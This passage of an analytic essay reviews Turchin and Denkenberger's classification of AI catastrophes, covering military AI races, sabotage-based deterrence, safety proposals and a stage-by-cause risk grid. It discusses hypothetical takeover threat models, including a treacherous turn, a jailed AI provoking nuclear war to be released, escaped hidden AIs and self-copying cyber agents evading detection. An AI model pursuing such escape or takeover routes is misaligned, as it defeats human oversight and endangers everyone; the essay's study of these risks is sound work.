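The systems of two countries could also fail together. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within an hour, partly because of high-speed automated trading. Turchin and Denkenberger feared that two military AIs could become unstable in the same way and attack each other with increasingly powerful cyberweapons. Nuclear missiles had already cut the length of a world war to half an hour, and this escalation could take minutes or even milliseconds.

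The comparison with the flash crash holds for speed but not for damage. The exchanges canceled thousands of the most extreme trades after the crash, but a missile strike can't be undone. Both AIs would also need permission to attack without human approval, so the danger depends partly on what armies allow their systems to do on their own.

Maas, who co-wrote the 2017 Hague report, returned to the subject in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023). The three counted anything that killed at least a million people across several regions as a global catastrophe, a much lower threshold than the end of civilization, but still doubted that autonomous weapons would reach it soon. They were more worried about AI in and around nuclear forces, and on this point they agree with Turchin and Denkenberger.

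They also described how AI could make nuclear war more likely by working well, a danger that the table mostly misses. If cheap underwater drones could follow every submarine that carries an enemy's nuclear missiles, a government might believe it could destroy those missiles before they were fired. The enemy, knowing this, might fire first. The same could happen if the enemy only believed that the drones could do this.

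Maas and colleagues, however, found that few states seemed interested in letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Most military uses of AI were fairly mundane, and some were old. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, claimed that a single logistics program used in the first Gulf War had repaid 30 years of spending on AI. Maas and colleagues also noted that armies often struggle to buy technology from private companies, whose products and ways of working don't suit them. This makes a merger look slower and less certain than it does in the 2018 chapter.

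Maas and colleagues cite the chapter in a note as one of "a few exceptions" to the neglect of military AI by people who study global catastrophes. This supports Turchin and Denkenberger's view that others had overlooked the subject. But Maas and colleagues don't discuss the chapter's claim that defense and AI development will merge, so the citation is little evidence about whether that claim is right.

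Keeping a person in charge is the usual safeguard against most of these failures, but it may not help much if the person has no time to think. *AI in War and by the Military*, a literature review by the research group MINT, describes how someone with too much data to check can end up accepting one recommendation after another. It also reports an experiment by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) in which language models played a war game. Overall, the models behaved much like human experts, but they differed on some key actions, and the results changed depending on how the researchers described the situation. A model like that might seem reliable in exercises and still give bad advice in a crisis.

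### Striking first

Turchin and Denkenberger warned that other countries would regard a serious attempt to build a world-dominating AI, even by a private company, as a military threat. A country that saw itself falling behind would have reason to attack the laboratories, chip factories or scientists while it still could. They thought this might apply to Russia and, to a lesser extent, to China. They cited the former world chess champion Garry Kasparov for the rule that a player who is losing an advantage must attack.

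Chess is poor evidence here, because a player whose attack fails loses only the game. Fearon's account of shifting power, described in the previous section, gives better support. Suppose a government thinks there is a probability *q* that its rival is about to gain an unbeatable AI, in which case it would lose everything. An attack would stop the rival with probability *s* and would cost the government a share *c* of everything it has, whether or not the attack works. Attacking is worthwhile if

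q × s > c

If attacks work half the time, secret sabotage that causes a 1% loss is worthwhile once *q* is above 2%, while a missile attack that causes a 30% loss is worthwhile only if *q* is above 60%. So a slight suspicion might justify sabotage, but a government should be fairly sure before it fires missiles.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued that this danger could be made a source of stability. They called their idea "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would have little reason to try to dominate the world through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favors deterrence over a race, explains that rivals would rely on secret sabotage and cyberattacks, with physical attacks as a last resort.

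Turchin and Denkenberger had already described the motive for such attacks in 2018. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy also borrowed from nuclear strategy that year, titling their article on the race for AGI "Beyond MAD?" The claim that the threat of attack could keep the peace was new in 2025.

Deterrence of this kind requires unusual conditions. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), states would need clear limits on AI development, ways to detect when someone crosses them, and both the ability and the will to respond. Security at the laboratories would have to keep out terrorists while still leaving foreign governments able to monitor and sabotage the work there.

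Most critics focus on what governments could know. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that monitoring a rival's progress is harder than the plan assumes. There is also no obvious point at which to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that each side would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and might start a war over unclear evidence. Neither side would have a good estimate of *q* in the inequality.

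Better security could make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* notes that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, missiles would be the only threat left. With the numbers above, a government that would have quietly interfered at 2% would instead have to wait until 60% and then start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned its lead in AI into a permanent advantage. On this view, states will threaten AI projects whether or not anyone recommends it, and the sensible response is to make the threats more predictable. This is a reasonable defense of the motive and agrees with the 2018 chapter, but it doesn't tell a government how to recognize the moment to act. Turchin and Denkenberger had also mentioned that project leaders who fear an attack may decide to work in secret, which makes that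 moment harder to recognize.

### Governments and companies since 2018

Armies have kept moving toward AI, as Turchin and Denkenberger expected. In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems, many of them drones, within two years. But a fleet of drones is far from a computer with the power to overrule parliament, and drones are the part of military AI that worried them least.

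Governments have also started to discuss whether people or AI should make military decisions. Maas and colleagues note that countries have been trying to govern autonomous weapons through the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the UN talks nor this agreement would stop a government that thought its rival was about to win.

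Private companies still lead AI development. Turchin and Denkenberger described that lead in 2018 but did not foresee that it would last after the military uses of AI had become obvious. They expected governments to take over promising research, but so far the American government has mostly left the companies in private hands and influenced them in other ways. It has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since 2022, and in 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each.

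Such contracts let companies work for the military without becoming part of it. According to MINT, OpenAI presents its national security work as help with tasks such as cyber defense, translation and logistics, subject to internal review. The 2018 chapter barely discusses companies that supply an army and try to set conditions. A government could still seize a company, especially in a war, so the prediction may yet come true.

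In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) came closer to what has happened. They still thought states might acquire AI companies, but they thought the most plausible way for people to build a mild form of superintelligence was gradual progress at several "self-improving organizations", with Google well ahead.

Both works assume that the United States and China are in a race. MINT's review reports Ó hÉigeartaigh's (2025) objection that the "race to AGI" is largely a story promoted in the West. Chinese public statements put more emphasis on modernizing the economy. If he is right, people who describe a race as unavoidable may be helping to start one, because each side can use the story to justify taking fewer safety precautions.

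### Four ways to avoid a military takeover

The 2019 article examines the peaceful alternatives from the end of the chapter in more detail. It calls a safety method "local" if it works on one AI and "global" if it protects people from every AI on Earth. Perfect control over the antibiotic AI would be a local solution, because it would not protect people from an AI that somebody else builds. Turchin wrote the first draft, and Denkenberger and Green, an ethicist at Santa Clara University, revised it. This is one of the few clear statements of how Turchin and Denkenberger divided their work.

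The main objection to a ban on AI is that it would be hard to enforce. Turchin and colleagues considered a United Nations agency modeled on the one that inspects nuclear plants, but it would have to act much faster and might need to use force against laboratories, which would make it a world government in practice. They thought countries would accept this only after a spectacular accident, such as a computer virus that crashed hundreds of airplanes into nuclear power plants. Closing the world's chip factories, which then numbered about 200, would be simpler, but there may already be enough computers to build a dangerous AI. They also rejected a ban as unethical because people would lose the benefits AI might bring.

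Goertzel proposed an AI nanny. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making the nanny safe would require solving almost every problem in making a self-improving AI safe. Somebody also has to put it in charge, either by conquest or through a world government, which doesn't exist. Turchin and colleagues suggested weaker versions, including a surveillance network with little intelligence. These are easier to control but more likely to miss something. The essay *Narrow AI Nanny*, which builds on their work, assumes that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe and that a limited AI is the only way to prevent one. It lists corruption and the private use of a government's AI among the dangers.

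**Many balanced AIs.** If thousands of AIs watch one another, they may stop any that goes wrong. But an attacker might need to succeed only once, for instance with an engineered virus that kills people before the other AIs can react. If each of 1,000 AIs independently had a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe that the others failed to stop, the probability of at least one such catastrophe in a year would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Adding AIs makes people safer only if it lowers the risk from each AI enough to outweigh the increase in their number. Bostrom and two co-authors had similarly found that a race with fewer teams was less risky.

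Giving AIs fixed goals is a local solution, with the weakness acknowledged earlier in the chapter. To make it global, somebody would have to enforce it everywhere, which brings back the difficulties of a ban or a nanny.

The journal published the referees' reports on the paper by Turchin and colleagues. One referee found the draft "somewhat chaotic and messy" and said that it mostly surveyed other people's work. Another thought its four main categories were too obvious to count as much of a classification, and questioned the assumption that world politics would stay more or less the same. In response, Turchin and colleagues shifted the focus to how local and global solutions fit together, which is the most useful part of the published version.

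They eventually favored solutions that could spread without conquest. One was to sell cheap AIs with limited abilities and built-in safeguards, so that most people wouldn't need to build their own. This might work for ordinary customers, but it would do less about the buyer their chapter had warned about, an army that wants an AI without those limits.

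## The 2018 classification: stage of AI against cause of disaster

Military AI is one of several dozen dangers in *Classification*. Turchin and Denkenberger sort them into a grid, with eight rows for how advanced the AI is when the disaster happens and ten columns for who or what causes it. The grid has 80 cells, ten times as many as Yampolskiy's.

The rows divide up the stages of narrow, young and mature AI:

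- Narrow AI covers the systems of 2018, which could play games or drive cars, and "robotic brains", which would also have some command of language and might run drones or home robots.
- Young AI starts with human-level AI and continues with the treacherous turn. After that comes a "jailed" AI, which has turned against its makers but can't get out, and a "hidden" AI, which has escaped but is too weak to take over.
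- Mature AI is first a singleton in control of the Earth, and later a galactic AI.

The first three columns are for disasters that people cause by mistake (human error), on purpose (human terror), or by taking a chance for their own benefit ("rational" risk-taking). The fourth is for bugs in the AI. The next three cover a bad relationship between AI and people, in which the AI has entirely different goals (misaligned), has misunderstood what people value ("wrongly aligned"), or faithfully serves malevolent people. The eighth is for the interaction of many agents, as in an arms race. The last two, which involve no agent, are for harm produced by a tool or an oracle (an AI that only answers questions) and for other disasters that happen because there is no AI to prevent them.

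Four of the ten columns contain half of the entries:

| Stage | Human error | "Rational" risk-taking | Misaligned AI | Interaction of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow AI now | Accident in critical infrastructure | Decisive advantage through narrow AI | | Unemployment |
| Robotic brains | Wrong command to a robot army | Early use of untested AI | | Economy that grows without people |
| Human-level AI | | | | Robots replace people |
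| Treacherous turn | | | AI kills people to dominate the world | |
| Jailed AI | | | AI causes a catastrophe in order to escape | |
| Hidden AI | | | AI uses people's atoms as material | |
| Singleton | | | Paperclip maximizer | Cold war between two AIs |
| Galactic AI | | | | Attack by an alien AI |

A disaster's place in the grid depends on what the AI can do and who is responsible. Suppose an officer sends the wrong order to an army of robots, and they attack everyone in sight. The robots have to find their way around and follow orders, but they don't have to match people at everything or improve themselves, so their AI is at the "robotic brains" stage. The cause is human error, because nobody wanted the attack and the robots did what the officer told them.

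Suppose the antibiotic AI from earlier has turned against its owners, who still have it on an isolated computer. It provokes a nuclear war, hoping they will let it out to help them. It is jailed because it has made its treacherous turn but hasn't escaped, and misaligned because it is pursuing a goal its owners don't share.

### What the rows and columns are for

Turchin and Denkenberger chose the rows because AI becomes more powerful over time, so a disaster's row gives a rough idea of how long people have to prepare. They chose the columns because the cause of a disaster shows whom to watch or regulate. For the robot army, that means programmers and operators, and there may be little time to prepare. For the jailed AI, they would blame safety researchers, or the organization that built the AI without enough safety research. They thought an arms race called for society-wide measures, because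 regulating one participant wouldn't stop the others.

The authors had added risk-taking for personal gain to Torres's categories of error and terror. They put "rational" in quotation marks because people who take such risks don't consider how many others are doing the same. A 2% chance of disaster may look acceptable to one company that expects a large profit. If ten companies each take an independent 2% risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

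Torres was also classifying people, whereas an AI can gradually become an agent itself. Turchin and Denkenberger allow that faults in how people program an AI's goals may count as human error, but they think the AI may count as an agent in its own right once it has a model of itself and final goals. The correct column for a disaster can therefore depend on its row.

### The empty cells

Turchin and Denkenberger fill in 26 of the 80 cells in their online manuscript and don't explain what a blank means. They call the entries "iconic examples" in the caption, so a blank may only mean that they had no well-known example.

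Half of the 54 blank cells result from agency passing from people to AI. The three columns for human causes have six entries, all in the two rows for narrow AI, which leaves 18 blank cells below them. The three columns for bad relationships between AI and people are empty until the treacherous turn, which accounts for the other nine.

Most of the blank cells seem to be unexplored rather than impossible. The cell for "rational" risk-taking with human-level AI is blank, but Turchin and Denkenberger write that a team may launch its AI before it is ready because a rival has launched first. They also give examples that would fit other blanks. A self-improving AI might fail to restart properly after rewriting its code, which would be a bug at the young stage. The owners of an escaped AI might send a copy to hunt it down, which could start a war between AIs while the first is still hiding. Even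 the cell for the absence of AI at the galactic stage could be filled, though it looks like a contradiction. In the row above, the entry in that column is apparently a singleton that ignores people, and a galactic AI could ignore them too.

Empty cells are most common where Turchin and Denkenberger expected the most danger. They estimated that the risk would peak between the first self-improving AI and the moment when one AI or a group of them gains global power, which is roughly the young stage. Only 6 of the 40 cells for young AI have an entry, compared with 12 of 20 for narrow AI and 8 of 20 for mature AI. The number of entries doesn't measure probability, but anyone using the grid to look for overlooked dangers should probably start with young AI.

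### Disasters with several causes

Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledged that an accident usually has causes at several levels, from weak regulation to careless operators. But they argued that most accidents have one main contributor, and that prevention should concentrate on it.

It can be hard to choose a single cause, as Turchin and Denkenberger's example of the 2018 Uber crash shows. They first blame the safety driver, which makes the cause human error. A page later, they write that the AI's ability to recognize pedestrians clearly needs improvement, which would make the cause a bug. They add that this probably requires better programming, but they count programmers' technical mistakes as human error.

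Suppose the antibiotic company launches its AI early because a rival is close behind, and the AI turns out to have the wrong goal. The disaster fits the columns for "rational" risk-taking, interaction of agents and misaligned AI equally well. Putting it in only one column hides that more caution, less competition or better goals might each have prevented it. Barrett and Baum's fault tree could show this with an AND gate.

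Some entries are in odd places. The cold war between two AIs is in the row for a singleton, which by definition has no rival. A doomsday weapon for blackmail is in the column for AIs that serve malevolent people, although the text describes an AI that builds one to gain power for itself. One could move these entries without changing the grid, but their placement makes it doubtful that Turchin and Denkenberger discovered many dangers by working through its cells. They say that the grid helps to identify overlooked risks, and they highlight late-stage halting as one of several new or underexplored scenarios, but halting was already in *A Map*, which sorted failures by level alone.

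### The order of the stages

Turchin and Denkenberger take the order of the rows from Yudkowsky and Bostrom and offer little argument for it. They do say that an AI might skip some steps and that other scenarios are possible.

Some of the middle rows describe an AI's situation more than its abilities, though it is reasonable to assume that AI will keep getting more powerful. For example, the difference between a jailed AI and a hidden one is whether it has escaped. A brilliant AI on an isolated computer may be far more capable than a mediocre one loose on the internet.

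A bigger problem is that Turchin and Denkenberger think a hard takeoff is more likely to start with an AI that works with its owners, for the reasons in their military chapter. If that AI turned on its owners only after becoming a full superintelligence, it would never be jailed or hidden, and its treacherous turn would come much later than the grid suggests.

### Colors instead of probabilities

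The classification does not include probabilities. The nearest substitute is the six-color scale that Turchin and Denkenberger published in *Futures*. They modeled it on the Torino scale for asteroids and linked each color to a level of effort that Tonn and Stiefel had suggested for preventing human extinction.

| Color | Chance of human extinction in 100 years | Level of effort | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
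| Purple | Imminent | Economy on a war footing | A world war about to begin |
| Red | 10–100% | Rationing and strict state control | Failure to control AI |
| Orange | 0.1–10% | Projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project | Full-scale nuclear war |
| Yellow | 0.001–0.1% | Major public programs | Eruption of a supervolcano |
| Green | 0.00001–0.001% | Minor tax incentives | Asteroid impact |
| White | Below 0.00001% | None | The Sun becomes a red giant |

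Turchin and Denkenberger rated AI red. In their forum post *Global Catastrophic and Existential Risks Communication Scale, similar to Torino scale*, they explained that people know how much prevention the most serious risks require, even though nobody knows how probable those risks are. Experts could therefore agree to rate AI red without having to defend a probability estimate.

It seems hard to know how much prevention a danger requires without some idea of how likely it is. Turchin and Denkenberger answer that the right response rarely depends on the exact probability. They say people should do nearly the same about an asteroid with a 5% chance of hitting the Earth as about one with a 25% chance. But on their own scale, 5% is orange and 25% is red, and only red calls for rationing.

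The rating for AI has a similar problem. Red starts at 10%, but another table in the same paper gives the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI as between 1% and 10%. The authors allow a risk's severity to affect its color, and that table lists the destruction of all life on Earth as the outcome of misaligned AI, so they can still defend the red rating. But then the public can't infer from the color that the chance is at least 10%.

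The scale also can't supply the probabilities missing from the grid, because it has only one color for each type of danger. A virus containing narrow AI and a singleton that stops working both come under AI, so their shared color can't help anyone decide which to work on first.

### The borrowed dates

The classification's main dates come from a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The researchers estimated when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 50% chance within 45 years, or by 2061, and Turchin and Denkenberger used that as their date for human-level AI.

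Turchin and Denkenberger misread two other results. They wrote that around 10% of researchers expected human-level AI as early as 2023, but the combined forecast was a 10% chance of it within nine years, or by 2025. An average of 10% could mean that every researcher thought it unlikely or that a tenth of them were certain. They also cited the survey for the idea that robotic brains could appear as early as 2024. The survey had no item on robotic brains, and the 2024 date was for AI that could translate about as well as an amateur fluent in both languages.

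The grid also has the date 2100 beside the singleton, without a source. If human-level AI arrives in 2061 and the remaining steps take weeks to years, as Turchin and Denkenberger say they may, the singleton should arrive in the 2060s.

Even the date of 2061 depended on the wording of the question. When Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, the combined forecast was 2138, 122 years away, although the two questions are logically similar. For the job of AI researcher, which matters most for self-improvement, the median answers ranged from about 2096 to 2140, depending on where respondents had been undergraduates. Turchin and Denkenberger also accepted the survey's dates but assumed a fast takeoff in their baseline, which most respondents doubted. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better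 than people at everything two years after reaching the level described in the 2061 question.

By December 2026, some of the forecasts looked far too late. Respondents had expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition in about 2050, but it could already solve problems at that level. They had also expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop worker by about 2022, several years before AI could write a good school history essay, but AI managed the essays first. This is a problem for the row on robotic brains, which is based on the assumption that language and robot bodies would develop together. AI's command of language was well ahead of the paper's description by 2024, but most AI ran in data centers rather than in robots.

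AI still can't do every physical and mental task better and more cheaply than people, so nobody can yet say whether 2061 is wrong. But forecasts have moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest large survey gives a median of 2047, 13 years earlier than a survey from the year before. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) reports that the median forecast on Metaculus for the first general AI system moved from 2055 to 2033 in about three and a half years.

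Recent forecasts still differ by decades. A panel of experts and skilled forecasters took the survey in LEAP's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) in spring 2026, and Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, gives their median date for AGI as 2050. By AGI, the panel meant AI that outperforms top experts at 90% of non-physical work for no more than five times the cost. Forecasters in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* gave a median of 2030 for AI that is better than people at every cognitive task, which sounds harder. Sarma and colleagues found that definitions explain much of the disagreement about dates, but that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

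The earliest dates are now very close. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They mean, roughly, an AI good enough that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI. Such an AI may be able to improve itself even if it can't do everything. Their forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate of how much AI has accelerated work at Anthropic, which Tadepalli thinks is too high.

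If strong AI is coming soon, AI might move from red to purple, because Turchin and Denkenberger suggested raising a risk one level if people have to act within about five years. They also wrote that AI would be purple if we could be sure that strong AI would arrive within a century and would probably be harmful. Evidence for an early date supports only the first of these two conditions.

### Where general-purpose models fit

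Turchin and Denkenberger expected AI to move beyond narrow domains and start improving itself at about the same time. The leading models of 2026 are hardly narrow, since they can translate, write programs and do mathematics, but they don't normally rewrite themselves. The grid has no row for this combination.

The closest match to today's models, and a fairly good one, is "prosaic AI", which Turchin and Denkenberger mention in a passage on human-level AI that doesn't improve itself. The term comes from AI researcher Paul Christiano and means a system built from existing methods, mainly neural networks. They thought such a system would have little ability to improve itself but could still be dangerous as a weapon or as a "global brain". The passage is in the article's section on narrow AI, but the grid puts human-level AI in the young stage, where AI does improve itself.

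The opposite combination, a narrow system that improves, also causes trouble. The row for robotic brains includes "self-improving" ransomware, a virus that pays people to give it new abilities.

One could also argue that today's models have reached the start of the young stage. Turchin and Denkenberger call this "seed AI" and say its makers would probably help it improve. Anthropic's use of AI to build better AI fits that description if a company and its models count as a single system, as they do in *Levels*. A model considered alone is still closer to prosaic AI.

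The choice of row for today's models matters because the rows are supposed to show how much time is left. By the paper's dates, a government that regards these models as robotic brains would expect human-level AI in about 35 years, while one that regards them as seed AI would conclude that the treacherous turn could be weeks away.

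## The disasters the classification assigns to each stage

Turchin and Denkenberger give more space to narrow AI than to any other stage, and several of the disasters they describe there could happen with AI no more capable than the models of 2026. It is harder to see how most of them would become global catastrophes, by which they mean events that end civilization or kill everyone. A virus that stops one country's trains, for example, would be a serious accident but not a global catastrophe.

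### Viruses and ransomware

Turchin and Denkenberger imagined a computer virus with some narrow AI. Unlike an ordinary virus, which follows fixed instructions, it could adapt to many kinds of hardware and use language well enough to trick people into installing it. It might understand very little about the world and still be better than any person at a few tasks. In 2018 few computers could hurt anyone directly, but Turchin and Denkenberger expected this to change as more cars, robots and household devices went online.

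The damage would depend on how many machines the virus reached and how much harm each could do. A virus in the controls of nuclear weapons would need to reach only a few machines to cause a disaster. Turchin and Denkenberger thought a virus that affected only one kind of system would not cause extinction. They were more worried about a virus that could infect almost any kind of system, or a "multi-pandemic" of many viruses at once, especially if a government had designed them to do as much damage as possible. A long computer failure could also kill people indirectly, because power, transport and food production now depend on computers. Denkenberger co-wrote a 2016 conference paper on how to feed everyone if industry stopped.

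If such viruses appeared gradually, antivirus companies could adapt and people could switch off the most vulnerable systems, but a sudden, coordinated attack would leave no time for either.

So far the change has been gradual. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers were using malicious software that uses AI to change its behavior while it runs. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Malware Now Actively Deployed, Says Google* quoted Google as calling such software "still nascent". Townsend (2026) reported in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* that by September 2026 criminals and states were increasingly using AI to automate their attacks and carry out more of them. Defenders seem to be coping. McBroom (2026) found in *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* that existing tools, which look for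 suspicious behavior, stop AI-written code before it runs. She works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells such tools, but the finding is plausible because malicious software has to do much the same things whether a person or an AI wrote it.

The most developed argument that AI cyberattacks could be a global danger is Dubber and Lazar's *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025). It describes military systems that would plan and carry out cyberattacks without human direction. Dubber and Lazar knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed one, and they considered independent decision-making the weakest part of the existing technology. But they thought that AI could already do most of the other work and that the main remaining task was to combine the parts. Like Turchin and Denkenberger, they don't assume superintelligence.

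Governments might want such agents because threatening another country's electricity, fuel and water is a powerful way to coerce it. A small country without nuclear weapons might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy destroyed its government. An agent that got out of control would be harder to stop than a drone, which eventually runs out of fuel. The agent could copy itself, and defenders would have to find every copy.

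Dubber and Lazar answer three objections:

- AI often fails in unfamiliar situations. They reply that computer networks follow well-defined rules, and that two viruses with no ability to adapt, WannaCry and NotPetya, did more than $14 billion of damage in 2017.
- A large AI model would be easy to notice when it copied itself. They reply that hackers have moved hundreds of gigabytes without timely detection.
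- Governments could ban these agents. They reply that software is much easier to hide and copy than nuclear material.

The answer about size is the least convincing. A hacker who steals data has to avoid notice only during the theft, but an agent has to avoid it for as long as it uses somebody else's powerful computers. Dubber and Lazar admit that a model spread over many distant machines would be slow, though they expect engineers to reduce the problem.

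Their idea of a catastrophe is also much milder. They place the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end of the scale, so an attack could be catastrophic in their sense without ending civilization. A virus also needs working computers, so if it shut down every power station, it would soon stop running, and the survivors could start again with machines that had been off. Whether enough people survived might depend on precautions that Dubber and Lazar recommend, such as manual controls for power and water, and paper copies of important records.

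Ransomware locks people's files until they pay. Turchin and Denkenberger imagined a version, which they called a "Bitcoin maximizer", that would keep its ransom money in cryptocurrency and use it to hire people. Some would install the program on other people's computers, and others would give it new abilities. The program could become harder to remove even if nobody wanted that, since each person would just be doing a paid job.

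To keep growing, the program would have to earn more from improvements than it spent on them. If each $100 of improvements brought in only $90, it would eventually run out of money. It would also have to judge the quality of what it bought, because criminals would sell it useless code or code that sent its money to them, and a program with only narrow AI might not detect this. Even a virus with a lot of money would not cause a global catastrophe until it controlled something people need to survive.

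### Drones, nuclear warnings and disease

In 2017 a campaign against autonomous weapons released *Slaughterbots*, a fictional video about tiny drones that recognize people and kill them. The classification refers to a joint manuscript on whether such drones could cause extinction, though an archived version names only one author. In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, Turchin first estimated the cost. If each drone costs $30 and kills one person, killing about ten billion people would cost at least $300 billion, even without practical difficulties. (The population in 2018 was about 7.6 billion, so $230 billion would have been closer.) He thought this was too much even for a superpower, which he assumed would spend at most $100 billion on such a weapon.

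That budget would pay for ten billion drones at $10 each, which is enough only if every drone succeeds. If one in ten gets through, the price has to fall to $1. He concluded that drones could become a global catastrophic risk under four conditions:

- AGI arrives well after good narrow AI and cheap manufacturing.
- Drones cost less than $1 each.
- Defenses against drones lag behind.
- Governments want drone swarms as a strategic weapon that can kill civilians.

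Turchin put the chance of extinction from drones at about 1%, without showing how he arrived at it. If the four conditions were independent and equally likely, each would need a probability of about 32% to give that figure. They probably aren't independent, since a government that wanted such a weapon would also try to make it cheap.

Maas and colleagues doubted that anyone could build enough drones in the near future. They reported that people bought around five million consumer drones in 2020. At that rate, ten billion would take 2,000 years. Turchin had relied on a forecast of 67 million sales in 2021, more than ten times as many. Maas and colleagues accepted that governments could greatly increase production, and that one drone might carry a weapon able to kill many people. But they pointed out that the number of those weapons would then become the limit. Turchin thought that drones were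 much more likely to contribute to the collapse of civilization during a world war than to kill everyone by themselves, a claim that is easier to defend.

A false alarm about nuclear missiles could start a war with existing weapons. Leaders may have only minutes to respond, and much of the response is automatic or planned in advance. Turchin and Denkenberger cite the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, whose quick intervention in 1983 kept a computer error from leading to war. An automated system might not have hesitated as he did.

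A nuclear war could certainly have global consequences. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reports an estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill over five billion people, because smoke would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Another team expects less smoke and a less severe outcome. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but could still end civilization. It is less clear that AI would start such a war. In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American think tank, examined ways AI might lead to a major war and judged them unlikely to cause one directly, partly because leaders usually try to calm a crisis and because people still oversee the weapons.

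Turchin and Denkenberger also feared that a small group could use narrow AI to help create several dangerous diseases at once. Experts disagree widely about the chance of extinction from engineered diseases. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, one pair of researchers considers it extremely low, while the philosopher Toby Ord puts it as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century.

Another RAND team, led by Michael Vermeer, took disease more seriously than nuclear war as an extinction threat. Vermeer described the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team tried to disprove its own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. It found that nuclear weapons would not cause extinction, because even the world's 12,000 or so warheads would leave survivors. Disease was a plausible threat, though very difficult to carry out.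 Even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to restore the species. An AI could also make the Earth uninhabitable by secretly arranging the production of greenhouse gases much stronger than carbon dioxide.

Vermeer's team concluded that none of this could happen by accident. That is evidence against extinction in the scenarios where a virus spreads too far or a warning system fails, but not against the collapse of civilization, which the team deliberately left out.

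### Slower ways to lose control

Narrow AI might also displace people without attacking anyone. Turchin and Denkenberger took one version of this idea from the American blogger Scott Alexander, who called it an "ascended economy". In his example, an automated mine sells metal to an automated factory, which makes machines for the mine. Both companies could grow forever without a human worker or customer. As people's work lost its value, they would lose their income and then their influence. Turchin and Denkenberger compared this to a species dying out because competitors take over its habitat, and thought people could be an "endangered species" in about 100 years.

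Jan Kulveit and colleagues gave a fuller account in 2025 under the name "gradual disempowerment". As Dubber and Lazar summarize it, AI could steadily reduce people's influence over the economy, culture and government without any sudden advance or hostile act. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government that depends on income tax, for example, has a reason to keep workers healthy and fairly content. That reason would be weaker if most of its revenue came from automated companies.

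Dubber and Lazar object that arguments of this kind show only that a disaster is conceivable, and give governments little idea of what to do. Mass job losses also would not necessarily lead to extinction, because the owners of the mines and factories could spend their profits on food or pay taxes that support everyone else. Extinction would require owners and governments in every country to lose control too. Turchin and Denkenberger acknowledged that competition law and welfare states restrain the same tendency in ordinary capitalism.

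Turchin and Denkenberger suggested that AI could make entertainment, such as games, virtual reality, artificial companions or drugs, so absorbing that people would give up normal life and stop having children. They pointed to Japan's *hikikomori*, people who withdraw from society, and to Facebook's news feed as a mild early case. The *hikikomori* are a small minority, though Turchin and Denkenberger described them as a whole generation.

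The process would also be slow. Suppose everyone became so absorbed that the population halved every 30 years. Eight billion people would fall to about 800 million after a century, roughly the population in the eighteenth century, and to below one million after about 390 years. By then, any group that had resisted the entertainment and kept having children would make up most of the population.

Turchin and Denkenberger also worried about a worldwide surveillance state, which they called "computer totalitarianism". It would rely on enormous amounts of data instead of great intelligence. A country might first use narrow AI to develop better weapons or strengthen its secret service, and so gain a decisive advantage. It might then unite the world by force while promising to protect it from other dangers.

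A dictatorship alone doesn't meet Turchin and Denkenberger's definition of a global catastrophe, so they added that such a complex society would be fragile and could collapse completely. MINT's review describes an argument by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) that AI could help a small group seize a state and keep it, because loyal AI systems could replace human supporters who might defect. AI replacements for soldiers might not refuse to fire on a crowd, as human soldiers can. A regime like this could be very hard to remove, which would make it worse for the people living under it but less likely to end in the collapse that the classification requires. It would also have to overcome every other armed state to become global.

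### The cost of having no AI

The last column of the grid covers the absence of AI. Turchin and Denkenberger thought superintelligence was our best chance of controlling advanced biotechnology and nanotechnology. If people delayed it for decades out of fear, they would face the dangers of those technologies without its help.

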